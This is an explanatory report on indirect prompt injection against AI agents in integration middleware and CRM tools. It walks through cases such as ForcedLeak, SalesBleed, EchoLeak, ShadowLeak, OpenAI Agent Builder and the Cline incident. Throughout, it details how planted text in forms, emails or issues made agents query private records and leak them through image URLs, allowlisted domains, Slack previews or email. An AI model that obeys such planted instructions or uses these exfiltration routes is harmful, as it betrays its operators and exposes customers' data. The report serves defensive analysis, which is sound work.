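# Language models in data integration middleware and attacks that cross from one company to another

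## What is data integration middleware, and what do language models do in it?

Data integration middleware is software that moves data between computer systems and converts it on the way, so that programs from different makers can exchange information such as orders, invoices and customer records. Companies use it internally, for example to keep a sales database and an accounting system in agreement, and to exchange data with one another. Often a vendor runs the software for many companies at once. For most of its history, integration middleware followed fixed rules. In the last few years, vendors have added language models that extract facts from emails, route messages and write summaries, and some companies let a model act on the result. A model that reads text from outside can mistake part of it for an instruction, or misread it, and the middleware may then spread the effects from one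 company's systems to another's.

### How the data moves

Suppose a supplier has to tell a retailer that a delivery will be late, but the supplier's warehouse system stores that information in a different format from the one the retailer's purchasing system expects. Integration middleware moves the data between the two systems through connectors, each of which reads from or writes to one outside system, such as a mailbox, a database or an online sales application. A mapping between two connectors is a set of rules for which field goes where and how to convert dates and units. MuleSoft's *What is iPaaS?* likens this layer to a universal translator between schemas (a schema lists the fields a system expects and the type of value each one takes).

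Every transfer needs a trigger. n8n, a maker of workflow software, offers several: an event in an application, a schedule, a call from another program over the web, another workflow, a chat message, or a person pressing a button. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2024), sells a service that watches chosen storage locations and processes any file that arrives, without anyone needing to look at it. The service then emits an event for each outgoing document, which can trigger delivery to business partners. Queues hold messages while a receiving system is busy or down. Many older arrangements don't use events and instead copy a batch of files every night.

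The main kinds of integration middleware differ in who runs the software and how standardized the data is. Long before cloud software, companies exchanged orders and invoices through electronic data interchange (EDI), which uses files in an agreed layout, often sent through a hosted intermediary. SPS Commerce is a current example of such an intermediary, and its network links retailers with their suppliers and logistics firms. Amazon's AWS B2B Data Interchange does a narrower job, translating EDI files to and from formats that newer software can read. Inside large companies, a separate line of products called the enterprise service bus connected systems on the company's own premises. Smartsheet's *iPaaS* traces the rise of cloud integration platforms to the enterprise service bus's inability to handle cloud applications. These platforms, such as Workato, are sold as integration platform as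 a service (iPaaS). Some suites can be run by either the vendor or the customer. IBM (2026), for example, sells IBM Integration both as a service that IBM runs and as software that the customer runs.

### Why one vendor has access to many companies

Connections are tedious to build. MuleSoft, an integration company owned by Salesforce, reported in 2026 on a survey of 1,050 IT leaders. The average organization had 957 applications, only 27% of them connected, and IT teams spent 36% of their time on new custom integrations. A vendor that has already built the connection to a large retailer can sell it to every one of that retailer's suppliers. SPS Commerce's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US regulators, describes such a service, in which customers connect once and can then transact with thousands of trading partners. With traditional software, a supplier's data maps to its retailers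 serve that supplier alone, whereas customers of a cloud service can share a map. SPS Commerce took in $751.5 million in 2025, and its largest customer accounted for less than 1% of that, which suggests how many companies use the same vendor's systems.

Each customer gets a tenant, its own separate area within the shared service. Software usually enforces this separation. SPS Commerce describes its customers as "logically separate tenants within a shared virtual infrastructure", so access rules rather than separate machines prevent one company from seeing another's orders. Sharing makes the service cheap, but it also means a flaw in a shared component can affect customers who have no dealings with each other.

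The vendor also needs permission to access its customers' other systems. It usually gets this through an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one service act in another on a customer's behalf without a password. An administrator at the retailer logs in to the purchasing system and approves a list of permissions, which determines what the token can do. The purchasing system then issues the token, and the vendor stores it and uses it whenever its connector reads or writes data. A vendor with thousands of customers may hold thousands of tokens, and anyone who steals them gets the same access.

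### The jobs that language models do

EDI works when both sides fill in the agreed fields, but people tend to report problems such as a late delivery by email instead. Microsoft notes in its supply chain software documentation that purchasing departments and their suppliers often communicate in unstructured email even when EDI is in place. A fixed mapping can't handle messages whose wording changes every time, so vendors have used language models to process them.

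One job of a language model in this middleware is to turn free text into fields. In n8n's *Information Extractor* step, the person building the workflow describes the fields they want, and a model fills them in from the incoming text. For example, it can extract an order number, a quantity and a date from a supplier's email about an order, saying that 240 of 400 cartons will arrive on the 14th. The builder can supply an example record instead of a description, but n8n then treats every field in the example as mandatory, which is a problem if the supplier's email gives no date.

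Models also route messages by content. Workato sells a step that takes a text and a list of categories and returns the best match, so that a complaint goes to one team and a delivery notice to another. If no category fits, the step returns an error unless the builder has added a "none of these" category. The step uses Anthropic's Sonnet 4 in most regions and an OpenAI model in Israel. The processing therefore involves at least one other company, which makes the model and sometimes also runs it.

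The same products usually offer summarizing too. Workato's OpenAI connector has ready-made actions to parse, categorize, translate and summarize text, and to draft emails. A summary is convenient for the next reader in the chain, but they may never open the original.

In all these jobs the model's output is text or a label, and another program or a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, such as database queries or email, and choose its next step. Microsoft sells an agent for roughly the situation described here. Microsoft's *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent* describes how it reads supplier emails, matches them to purchase orders and sorts them into four classes. If the supplier confirms an order, the agent marks the order as confirmed. If the supplier asks for a change, the agent extracts the request and highlights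 it. If the supplier cannot fulfill the order, the agent cancels it, and anything unclear goes to a person. The agent also drafts follow-up emails, which a user normally reviews. Administrators can let the agent send these emails without review, but this option is off by default.

Farmlands Cooperative, a rural supplier in New Zealand, uses a Microsoft agent of this kind. According to Microsoft's *Reinventing source-to-pay with agentic ERP*, the agent handles half of the cooperative's purchase order email and should save about 20 hours a week. (ERP, enterprise resource planning, is software for managing a company's orders, stock and accounts.) Farmlands staff still approve the changes suppliers request.

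Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting to outside tools and data sources through programs called MCP servers. A server presents a list of tools with written descriptions. The model picks one and fills in the inputs, and the server does the work in the system behind it and returns the result as more text for the model to read. Microsoft offers MCP servers for its ERP software, so an agent from another maker can query a company's purchasing data in the same way as Microsoft's own. The July 2026 version of the standard simplified the exchange to plain requests and responses and, as Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) notes, tightened the rules on authorization.

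### How common this is

Official statistics count firms that use AI at all, with no separate figure for language models in integration middleware. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at between 17% and 20% of US businesses from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, citing a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reported just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. These figures count every firm equally, regardless of size. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is probably the better guide here, since large firms have the most systems to connect.

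Industry numbers are far higher. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026), which draws on the same survey as MuleSoft's figures, reports an average of 12 agents per organization, with 83% of organizations saying that most or all of their teams have adopted agents. The respondents were IT managers at firms with at least 1,000 employees, and the sponsor sells agents and the software that connects them. The survey's MCP figure needs care because Salesforce reports that 39% of organizations support the protocol or plan to, while MuleSoft describes the same 39% as using it.

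The best evidence that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread is its number of downloads. On the project's own blog, its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so we can't tell from this figure how many companies use MCP, let alone how many let agents read their suppliers' mail.

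### When data can act as an instruction

A fixed mapping cannot follow instructions contained in the data it handles. AWS's *Welcome* page for its EDI service describes the usual arrangement, in which the service converts the incoming file to a standard structure and then applies a template that the customer wrote. If the template copies the seventh field into the delivery date and that field contains a sentence, the sentence ends up in the date column or a format check rejects the record.

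(Ordinary software has had its own version of the problem. A program that pastes a field into a database command can end up executing part of the field. Programmers have a dependable cure for that one, which is to send the command and the value separately.)

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one text. The builder of a workflow might write an instruction to extract the delivery date, the software adds the supplier's email to it, and the model works out what to do from the combined text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) identifies a weakness in this arrangement, which is that many applications combine the developer's instructions with other people's data and have no reliable way to keep the two separate.

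Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker with no authority over the system places instructions in data that a model later reads and follows. The name comes from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, most work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead leave text where an application was likely to retrieve it, or send it in by email, without ever using the application directly. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications built on GPT-4. They also noted that models were becoming intermediaries to other programs, so anyone who steered the model might also steer those programs.

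The definition depends on authority because text that influences a model's output is not necessarily an attack. The retailer gives the model a supplier's email so that the email will affect the output, and Microsoft makes this point when explaining why it does not count every injection as a security flaw. A supplier is entitled to report a delay and have the retailer's records updated, but not to decide which accounts the retailer's agent looks up. The two harms that concern Microsoft are exfiltration, which is the unauthorized sending of data out of a system, and actions that run with the user's credentials but that the user never intended.

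Models do not always obey the instructions they read. Khodayari and colleagues found about 15,300 injections on public web pages and ran 5,200 trials with 13 models. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Those injections were mostly crude and repetitive, and none targeted a particular company's workflow, so the rates may not hold for supplier email.

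When the model runs also matters. In AWS's *Generative AI-assisted EDI mapping*, a model writes the mapping code once, from sample documents, while the customer is setting up the service. The customer sees how closely the result matches the sample (19 matching lines out of 20 gives a score of 95%) and can edit the code. After that, the code is an ordinary fixed rule, and the messages it processes never reach the model. A bad sample could still produce a bad rule, but a supplier can't influence the model by putting instructions in a later delivery notice.

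### A supplier, a vendor and a retailer

In the full version of the late delivery example, a supplier sends a delivery message to an integration vendor that works for a retailer. The vendor's models turn the message into fields, route it and summarize it. A connector writes the result into the retailer's order system, where the retailer's agent reads it. The agent can look up accounts and send email, and nobody reviews the email before it is sent. The example is invented, but each part resembles a product on sale.

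| Step | Who controls it | Where data changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier writes the delivery message | Supplier | From supplier to vendor |
| A model extracts order number, quantity, date and remarks | Vendor sets the prompt and the fields; a model provider may run the model | From vendor to model provider and back |
| A model chooses a category, which decides where the message goes | Vendor, with the same provider | As above |
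| A model writes a short summary | Vendor, with the same provider | As above |
| A connector writes fields and summary into the order system | Vendor, using an OAuth token that the retailer granted | From vendor to retailer |
| The agent reads the record, looks up an account and sends an email | Retailer sets the agent's instructions, tools and permissions; a model provider may run the model | From retailer to model provider and back, then to whoever receives the email |

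Every row after the first is a hop, one passage of data through a model or system between the sender and the final recipient. Requests to the model provider may also pass through an LLM router, a service that forwards them and returns the answers.

The supplier controls only the words of the message and nothing else in the table. By the time those words reach the agent, they are in the retailer's own order system, where the vendor's connector wrote them using a valid token. An access log would show a routine write by a trusted partner. The vendor can test its prompts carefully without knowing what the retailer's agent can do with a summary, while the retailer, which can restrict the agent, may never see the original email.

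## How does text from outside a company become an instruction inside it?

An outsider's text becomes an instruction when an agent inside the company reads it and acts on it with permissions the outsider doesn't have. The outsider can enter the text in a field open to the public, without breaking in. The company's software stores it, and an employee later asks an agent to look at it. Security researchers demonstrated this on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, in 2025 and again in 2026. The second demonstration got past a control that Salesforce had added after the first.

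### From a public form to an agent's reply

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, in which companies keep records of their customers, prospects and deals. Its standard Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website. Whatever a visitor types there goes into the CRM as a lead, a record of a possible customer. Much like the vendor's connector in the late delivery example, the form carries an outsider's words into the company's own database. The visitor needs no account and no previous dealings with the company. The description field takes free text so that prospective customers can explain what they need.

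At first nothing happens. An instruction in a stored lead is just an odd paragraph in a table, and it can sit there unnoticed for a long time, as Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, points out. It takes effect only when an employee asks the agent to process the lead, or when an automatic trigger starts the agent without anyone asking. (News coverage calls such attacks "zero-click", which means that nobody has to click on a malicious link. In both Salesforce cases an employee still had to make a request, but it was the kind of request that companies buy Agentforce to handle.)

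The model receives the lead together with the employee's request. If it treats the sentences an outsider planted in the lead as part of its task, it follows both the employee's request and the outsider's. Because the agent can query the CRM, the outsider's instructions can involve records unrelated to the lead.

The attacker still has to get the data out, and does so through a channel that the company already permits. In both Salesforce cases, the attack used images. A chat window that shows an image stored on another site has to request it from that site, and the request can carry data. The security company Zenity traces this technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent.

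### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone misuses to do something they lack the authority to do themselves. Norm Hardy described the standard example in 1988. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to a billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the file.

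Agentforce was in the same position as the compiler. According to Antipov, the agent could look up any record the employee was allowed to see. An access check on each query would correctly find that the employee's rights permitted it, but would not check who wanted the query made.

The usual fix is to run each request with the permissions of whoever made it. Hardy's compiler would then have tried to open the output file with the user's permission instead of its own, and failed. This is hard to do with an agent because nothing in the model's output reliably shows which sentence led to which query. If a system could trace each query to the sentence behind it, it could easily refuse the malicious ones, since the person who wrote the lead has no permissions in the CRM. Salesforce concedes in a paper on its own defenses that no method is certain to prevent injection.

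### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can use an agent to steal data only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta." If an agent reads strangers' messages and can post to the web but has no access to private data, an attacker can take it over but will find nothing worth stealing. If it has private data and a way to send it out but never reads outside text, the attacker can't instruct it. If it lacks only a way to send information out, it can still give an employee a wrong answer, but the records stay in the company.

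Sales agents tend to have all three. Companies use these agents to read inquiries from strangers and compare them with customer records, and the replies appear in a browser that loads images.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an injected instruction can also do damage without sending anything out, for example by canceling an order. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* for August 14 and August 25, 2025, name ten standard Agentforce actions that would from then on need a person's confirmation because of the danger of prompt injection. They include canceling an order, finalizing a new delivery time and resetting a password. Looking up records and displaying an answer are not among the ten, and an attacker who wants data needs little more than those two.

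### ForcedLeak

Noma Security, a company that tests and protects AI systems, reported the first of the two flaws to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, and named it ForcedLeak. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on the industry's usual severity scale. In the attack that The Hacker News (2025) describes, the attacker put hidden instructions in the description field of a Web-to-Lead form. When an employee later asked Agentforce a routine question about incoming leads, the agent followed those instructions as well as answering the question. It queried the CRM for sensitive lead information, which then left the company in a request for an image.

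Salesforce already had a safeguard that should have stopped the last step. Its pages listed the sites from which the browser could load content, and an attacker's site would not normally be on the list. But the list was out of date, and one domain on it had expired. Anyone could buy that domain for as little as $5 and use it as an approved address.

Attackers could reach data including customer contact details, information about deals in progress and internal communications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Any organization that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on was potentially exposed. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reported that the risk was greatest where agents regularly processed leads from outside.

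Salesforce acknowledged the report on July 31. It regained control of the expired domain, and on September 8, six weeks after Noma's report, it began enforcing a control called Trusted URLs. Each customer's administrators keep a list of approved web addresses, and the software checks the agent's output against it. According to PromptArmor, a security vendor, the software replaces any address not on the list with a placeholder before a reply appears in the Salesforce web application. Noma published its findings later in September.

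In its alert to customers, Salesforce described the new control as a defense against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". Salesforce assumes that the agent may follow the planted text, and the control is meant to limit the harm if it does.

The published accounts of ForcedLeak describe a demonstration by researchers, and none names a customer that lost data. Customers were also advised to search their existing leads for unusual instructions, which was sensible because blocking a route by which data could leave does not remove text that someone has already planted.

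### SalesBleed

Zenity reported the second set of flaws on June 1, 2026, less than nine months after Salesforce began to enforce Trusted URLs. The company published its findings on September 24 under the name SalesBleed. (Another firm, Capsule Security, had found a separate Agentforce injection through public forms in between. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) lists that one as patched.)

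*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack that began the same way as the earlier one, with hidden instructions in a Web-to-Lead form. The instructions took over the agent when it processed the record in the normal course of business. No expired domain was available this time, but a flaw in Trusted URLs meant that it failed to remove certain addresses that were not on the list. The employee's browser then loaded an image from one of these addresses, which sent the data out as in 2025.

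Data could also leave through Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns. Slack fetches a preview of a linked page as soon as the link appears in a message. If the agent posted a link that contained data, Slack's request for the preview sent the data out, even if nobody opened the link.

Zenity's demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. According to 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, the part of Agentforce that handled general CRM questions had access to the accounts table as well as to leads, at least in the researchers' test environment. The accounts table describes the companies a firm does business with, so a form on that firm's website could expose facts about companies that had never used Agentforce. Zenity stressed that an attacker could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach. The amount of data within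 reach depended on the permissions each customer had set, and the published reports give no figures.

Antipov reports that the agent could show the employee a notice that security policy had blocked some content, even though the request containing the data had already gone out. The planted lead also stayed in the table, so every later question about that lead could trigger the instruction again.

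Another flaw was that Agentforce's action for replying in a Slack conversation could post without human confirmation and without clearly showing who had started it. An outsider who had planted a lead could therefore have used the company's own agent to send phishing messages to its staff. Salesforce had announced in August 2025 that it was applying human confirmation to all of Agentforce's standard actions, but the Slack action either fell outside that category or was missed.

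According to Poireault, Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs flaw on August 18, 2026, and Zenity confirmed the fix a day later. Starting around August 20, posts in Slack showed who was responsible for them. The last fix makes the agent ask for confirmation before it takes risky actions in Slack. Zenity confirmed that fix on September 21, sixteen weeks after the first report.

三村 found no sign in the published material that anyone had used SalesBleed against a real company, and the same appears to be true of ForcedLeak. This is somewhat reassuring, but a theft of this kind would be easy to miss because the lead arrives through the proper form, the query stays within an employee's rights, and a browser then loads a picture. To find the theft, a company would have to look for it and know what an injected instruction looks like.

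### The case for closing exits first, and its limit

Salesforce's response to ForcedLeak and its first repair after SalesBleed each blocked a route by which data could leave. Later changes in Slack added a label and a human approval step. None of these changes stops the agent from following instructions it finds in a record. Salesforce also has measures aimed at the model itself, and its paper on defenses lists one, called "instruction defense", for the prompts it sends. Whatever its effect, an agent still followed instructions planted in a lead in 2026.

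Both of Salesforce's fixes blocked ways for data to leave, and there is a good case for starting there. Willison insists that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three ingredients, and he considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest to remove. A sales agent that can't read leads, or can't look up customers, is of little use, but one that can't display images from unknown websites is only slightly less convenient.

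An exit control also doesn't depend on what the model does. The software checks an address against a list and gets the same answer every time, however persuasive the planted text was. Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security because an attacker will keep trying until they find the remaining 1%, and by that standard a model that resists most injections fails. A filter can fail too, as Zenity showed, but that failure was a specific bug that Salesforce could find and fix for all its customers at once. Nobody knows how to fix a model's readiness to follow instructions in the same way.

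The approach only works if someone knows every way data can leave and keeps watching all of them. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators have to add every outside domain their agents need to the list of approved addresses, or risk disrupting the service. Any of those domains could later expire, which was the original problem in ForcedLeak. New connections also add new ways for data to leave. For example, Trusted URLs dealt with replies in the Salesforce web application, while Slack fetched links itself.

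Other companies have had similar problems. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reports three new ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a year after an earlier leak there. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a flaw, since patched, that let chats leak despite a restrictive mode. Both came to light within the last few weeks, so vendors that know about this problem and are working on it still miss ways for data to leak.

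Some agents need to send information outside the company. The retailer's agent in the late delivery example has to email suppliers as part of its job. A list of approved addresses would help, but the supplier who wrote the message would probably be on it. Protecting such an agent requires limiting what it can look up or keeping outside text away from the component that chooses its actions.

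## What other attacks have been demonstrated, and which have really happened?

Researchers have used planted text to extract private data from products made by Microsoft, OpenAI and several smaller vendors, much as they did with Salesforce. These demonstrations prove that a route works, but not that anyone has used it. Many web pages now contain instructions for language models, though very few try to steal anything. In February 2026, an injection reportedly helped an unknown attacker install unwanted software on the computers of a coding tool's users. Attackers also used one of the victim's own AI tools in the $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, but news reports of Binance's investigation don't mention injection.

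### Email

In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated a flaw, which became known as EchoLeak, that let an outsider use email to extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. It first searches for relevant passages and then gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send them an email, and text from that email could end up among the passages. If the email contained instructions, Copilot could follow them, collect private material from the employee's other Microsoft 365 services and put it into a web address that carried it out of the company.

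Willison (2025) recognized EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack he had seen in a dozen products. Information Security Buzz called it the first known zero-click exploit in a major AI assistant. Both descriptions seem fair, since the method of extracting data was familiar but few earlier targets had held so much of a company's mail and documents. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

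A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes a report on them. The attacker again sent an email, which the agent read while working through the user's inbox. BeyondMachines reports that the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers and that nothing on the user's screen showed it. A company that monitors traffic from its own computers might have caught the browser requests in the Salesforce cases, but it could not have seen a request sent from OpenAI's servers.

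The researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak only with Gmail. BeyondMachines notes that the method extends to any other source Deep Research can connect to, including HubSpot, which holds customer records, and SharePoint, which holds company documents. Fox News reported that OpenAI has since patched the flaw.

In January 2026 Willison described a flaw in the email software Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an instruction in one email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman restricted the sites from which its software could load images, but it allowed a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there that stores the data sent to it.

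Unlike the expired domain in ForcedLeak, the domain that Superhuman had approved still belonged to Google, and data leaked through it anyway. This is a harder problem for anyone who keeps a list of safe addresses, because ordinary work may require a large cloud company's domain that strangers can also use. The same problem came up a few months later, when PromptArmor (2026) got OpenAI's Codex agent to leak a user's emails, including legal correspondence and financial plans, also to a Google Form.

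### Forms and workflow builders

The test that most resembles the late delivery example is PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*. Agent Builder, an OpenAI product, lets people without programming skills assemble agents into a workflow. PromptArmor tested it about a week after its release, using a workflow that a sales team might build. The agents reached Google's and Salesforce's systems through tools from Zapier, an integration company, so the data passed through four companies' services.

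The workflow had three agents. The first read entries in a Google Form that prospective customers could fill in. The second fetched the contacts and leads added to Salesforce in the past week. The third received both sets of data, wrote emails to prospects and could create customer records. PromptArmor's researchers submitted a form entry containing an injection, and the third agent emailed them the Salesforce contacts.

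In PromptArmor's account, the connectors read the form, looked up the records and sent the email as the builder had allowed, with no sign of a fault. The agent's job was to email strangers, so the attack didn't need an image or a badly chosen list of websites.

PromptArmor then repeated the test with a guardrail, a step in which another model checks the data for signs of an attack and stops the workflow if it finds any. The researchers put the guardrail just before the third agent and left it on its default settings, which used GPT-4.1 mini and required 70% confidence to raise an alarm. The guardrail let the text through. PromptArmor's explanation is that a guardrail built on a language model can fall for the same tricks as the agent it protects. That is plausible, but a single injection and a small model that is now old can't tell us how often such a check fails. (The first agent had noticed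 the injection and passed it on regardless, a problem for any chain of agents.)

The result also depended on the researchers' choice to let the third agent send email without a person's approval. A salesperson who saw a draft full of other customers' details would probably have stopped it. PromptArmor answers that it has seen companies build similar workflows without an approval step, and that people automate such work so that they don't have to be involved. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is hard to dispute that approving every email would remove much of the benefit of automation.

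Capsule Security's test of Agentforce also extracted data by email. According to an account on longform.social, a single entry in a public lead form made the agent fetch many lead records and email them to the attacker.

Tenable, a security company, built a test agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's equivalent of Agent Builder. It used what it called a simple prompt injection to make the agent break its core instructions and disclose several customers' records. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a customer-service agent that revealed the names of its data sources and the tools it could use. Researchers then got the agent to hand over complete customer records.

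These tests are directly relevant to shared services. An agent that can look up every customer's records, and has only a written instruction to show each customer their own, separates customers' data much less reliably than access rules do. Wording the instruction more carefully doesn't change what the agent can retrieve.

Outsiders can also attack the tools used to build agents. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* covers AgentForger, a flaw that Zenity found in ChatGPT's agent builder. Clicking a malicious link could set up a rogue agent inside an employee's company workspace without the employee typing a prompt. OpenAI removed the URL feature that made this possible, and TechRadar reports no detected abuse.

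### Instructions on the public web

Demonstrations don't show how often people plant instructions in practice. Khodayari and colleagues searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches by hand to exclude tutorials and news articles about injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

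The rest of the study's 15,387 injections came from two search services that scan internet-connected servers. The researchers used those services to find more injections, so only the Common Crawl figure indicates how common injections are.

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
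| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a website or a person | 1,521 |
| Obtain data | 13 |

Some injections had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Of the 13 meant to obtain data, nine targeted the application's own instructions and four targeted other secrets.

The injections are mainly attempts by website owners to fend off programs that copy their pages. Site operators placed about four in five of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Only 220 were in comments and other user contributions, the group most like a stranger's entry in a company's form.

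A few attempts do aim at a company's internal work. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 that tried to get a job candidate a better assessment from hiring software, and another 157 that tried to make a model run commands, for example to delete a database. Most of the attempts to run commands or steal data seemed to target customer-support agents. The researchers consider even a small number of these worrying because support agents can often access customer data and systems that carry out transactions.

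The study is good evidence that planted instructions exist outside laboratories, but weak evidence about the danger to integration middleware. Supplier emails, support tickets and form entries aren't on the public web, and an attacker who wants a particular company's data has no reason to post the instruction there. A search for known phrases will also miss instructions that are worded differently. The 13 attempts at data theft are therefore not an estimate of how many such messages companies receive.

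### The Cline incident

Cline is an AI coding tool whose developers keep its code on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a problem by opening an issue, which is like a support ticket. In December 2025, the project added a workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude read new issues and gave a first response, to save the maintainers time.

The Hacker News (2026) explains that the workflow gave Claude far more permissions than it needed. An instruction in an issue's title could make the agent run commands, and an attacker could then use a weakness in the project's build system to reach its official releases. The security researcher Adnan Khan published the flaw on February 9, 2026, after testing it on a copy of the project. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited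 it eight days later.

The attacker published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry from which developers download software. According to OSV's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the new version also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that Cline's users had not asked for. A monitoring service flagged the release as suspicious after 14 minutes, but it remained available for about eight hours. The program normally had around 90,000 downloads a week.

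In this real incident, a stranger's text appears to have crossed from one organization's systems to other people's computers. The text entered through a public form and reached an agent with excessive permissions, and the attacker obtained a credential that other people's computers trusted. Cline's users had no way to know that a model read the project's issues or to check what it could do.

Accounts differ on how well established the injection is. Snyk says that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had published, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" did so. In its own summary, Cline refers to a compromised token, the credential used to publish the release, and says that no malicious code was delivered. The company also reported no evidence that user data was exposed.

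The damage was small largely because of what the attacker chose to add. Someone who can add a legitimate program to an official release could add a harmful one just as easily. The dates also suggest that the attacker may have learned where to look from Khan's publication. Cline's publishing token was still valid eight days later, and the company revoked it only on the day of the attack.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

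The theft from Binance was far larger, and the role of AI in it is much less clear. On October 29, 2026, attackers began moving cryptocurrency out of the exchange's internet-connected wallets and continued for nearly four hours. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Binance published its first findings on November 3.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) traces the main intrusion to September, when a Binance engineer took part in what seemed to be a job interview. The interviewers gave the engineer an assignment that contained malicious code, and the engineer opened it on a work computer. On October 20 the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two colleagues who worked on the company's wallets. Nine days later they carried out the theft from one colleague's machine,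 using credentials stolen from the other's.

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) explains what the tool was for or how it gave access to other people's computers. The attackers may have used an injection, but they wouldn't have needed one, because they already controlled an engineer's computer and could presumably give the tool instructions as that engineer.

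Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element. The fake recruiter, the malicious download and the stolen credentials were all familiar, and none required a model. In Segal's view, security experts have spent years asking what hackers could do with AI but have paid little attention to what hackers could do with the AI their victims already use.

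Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had access to more than it should have. This incident resembles the injection cases because a tool with access to many employees' systems is useful to anyone who can direct it, whether from a stolen laptop or through a planted email.

Neither Binance nor Cline is a confirmed case of one company losing data or money because of an injection that came through another company's systems. Binance certainly suffered a loss, but no injection is known to have caused it. Cline was likely hit by an injection, but the known harm was slight. There may also be thefts that nobody has noticed or made public.

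### When vendors call it a vulnerability

As their responses to the cases above show, vendors disagree with researchers, and sometimes with each other, about whether an agent that follows planted instructions has a security flaw.

| Product | Where the text entered | What it reached | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Email | The employee's Microsoft 365 data | Microsoft learned of the flaw in January 2025 and fixed it in May | Willison; Information Security Buzz |
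| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak) | Email | A Gmail inbox | OpenAI patched it | Fox News |
| Superhuman | Email | Dozens of other emails | Superhuman gave it high priority and fixed it | Willison |
| OpenAI Agent Builder | Google Form | Recent Salesforce contacts and leads | OpenAI acknowledged the general risk and advised builders on protections | PromptArmor |
| Agentforce (Capsule's test) | Public lead form | Many lead records | Salesforce accepted that the injection was a problem but attributed the data's exit to configuration | longform.social |
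| Cline | GitHub issue | The credential for publishing releases | Cline withdrew the release and revoked the token on February 17, 2026 | AI Incident Database |

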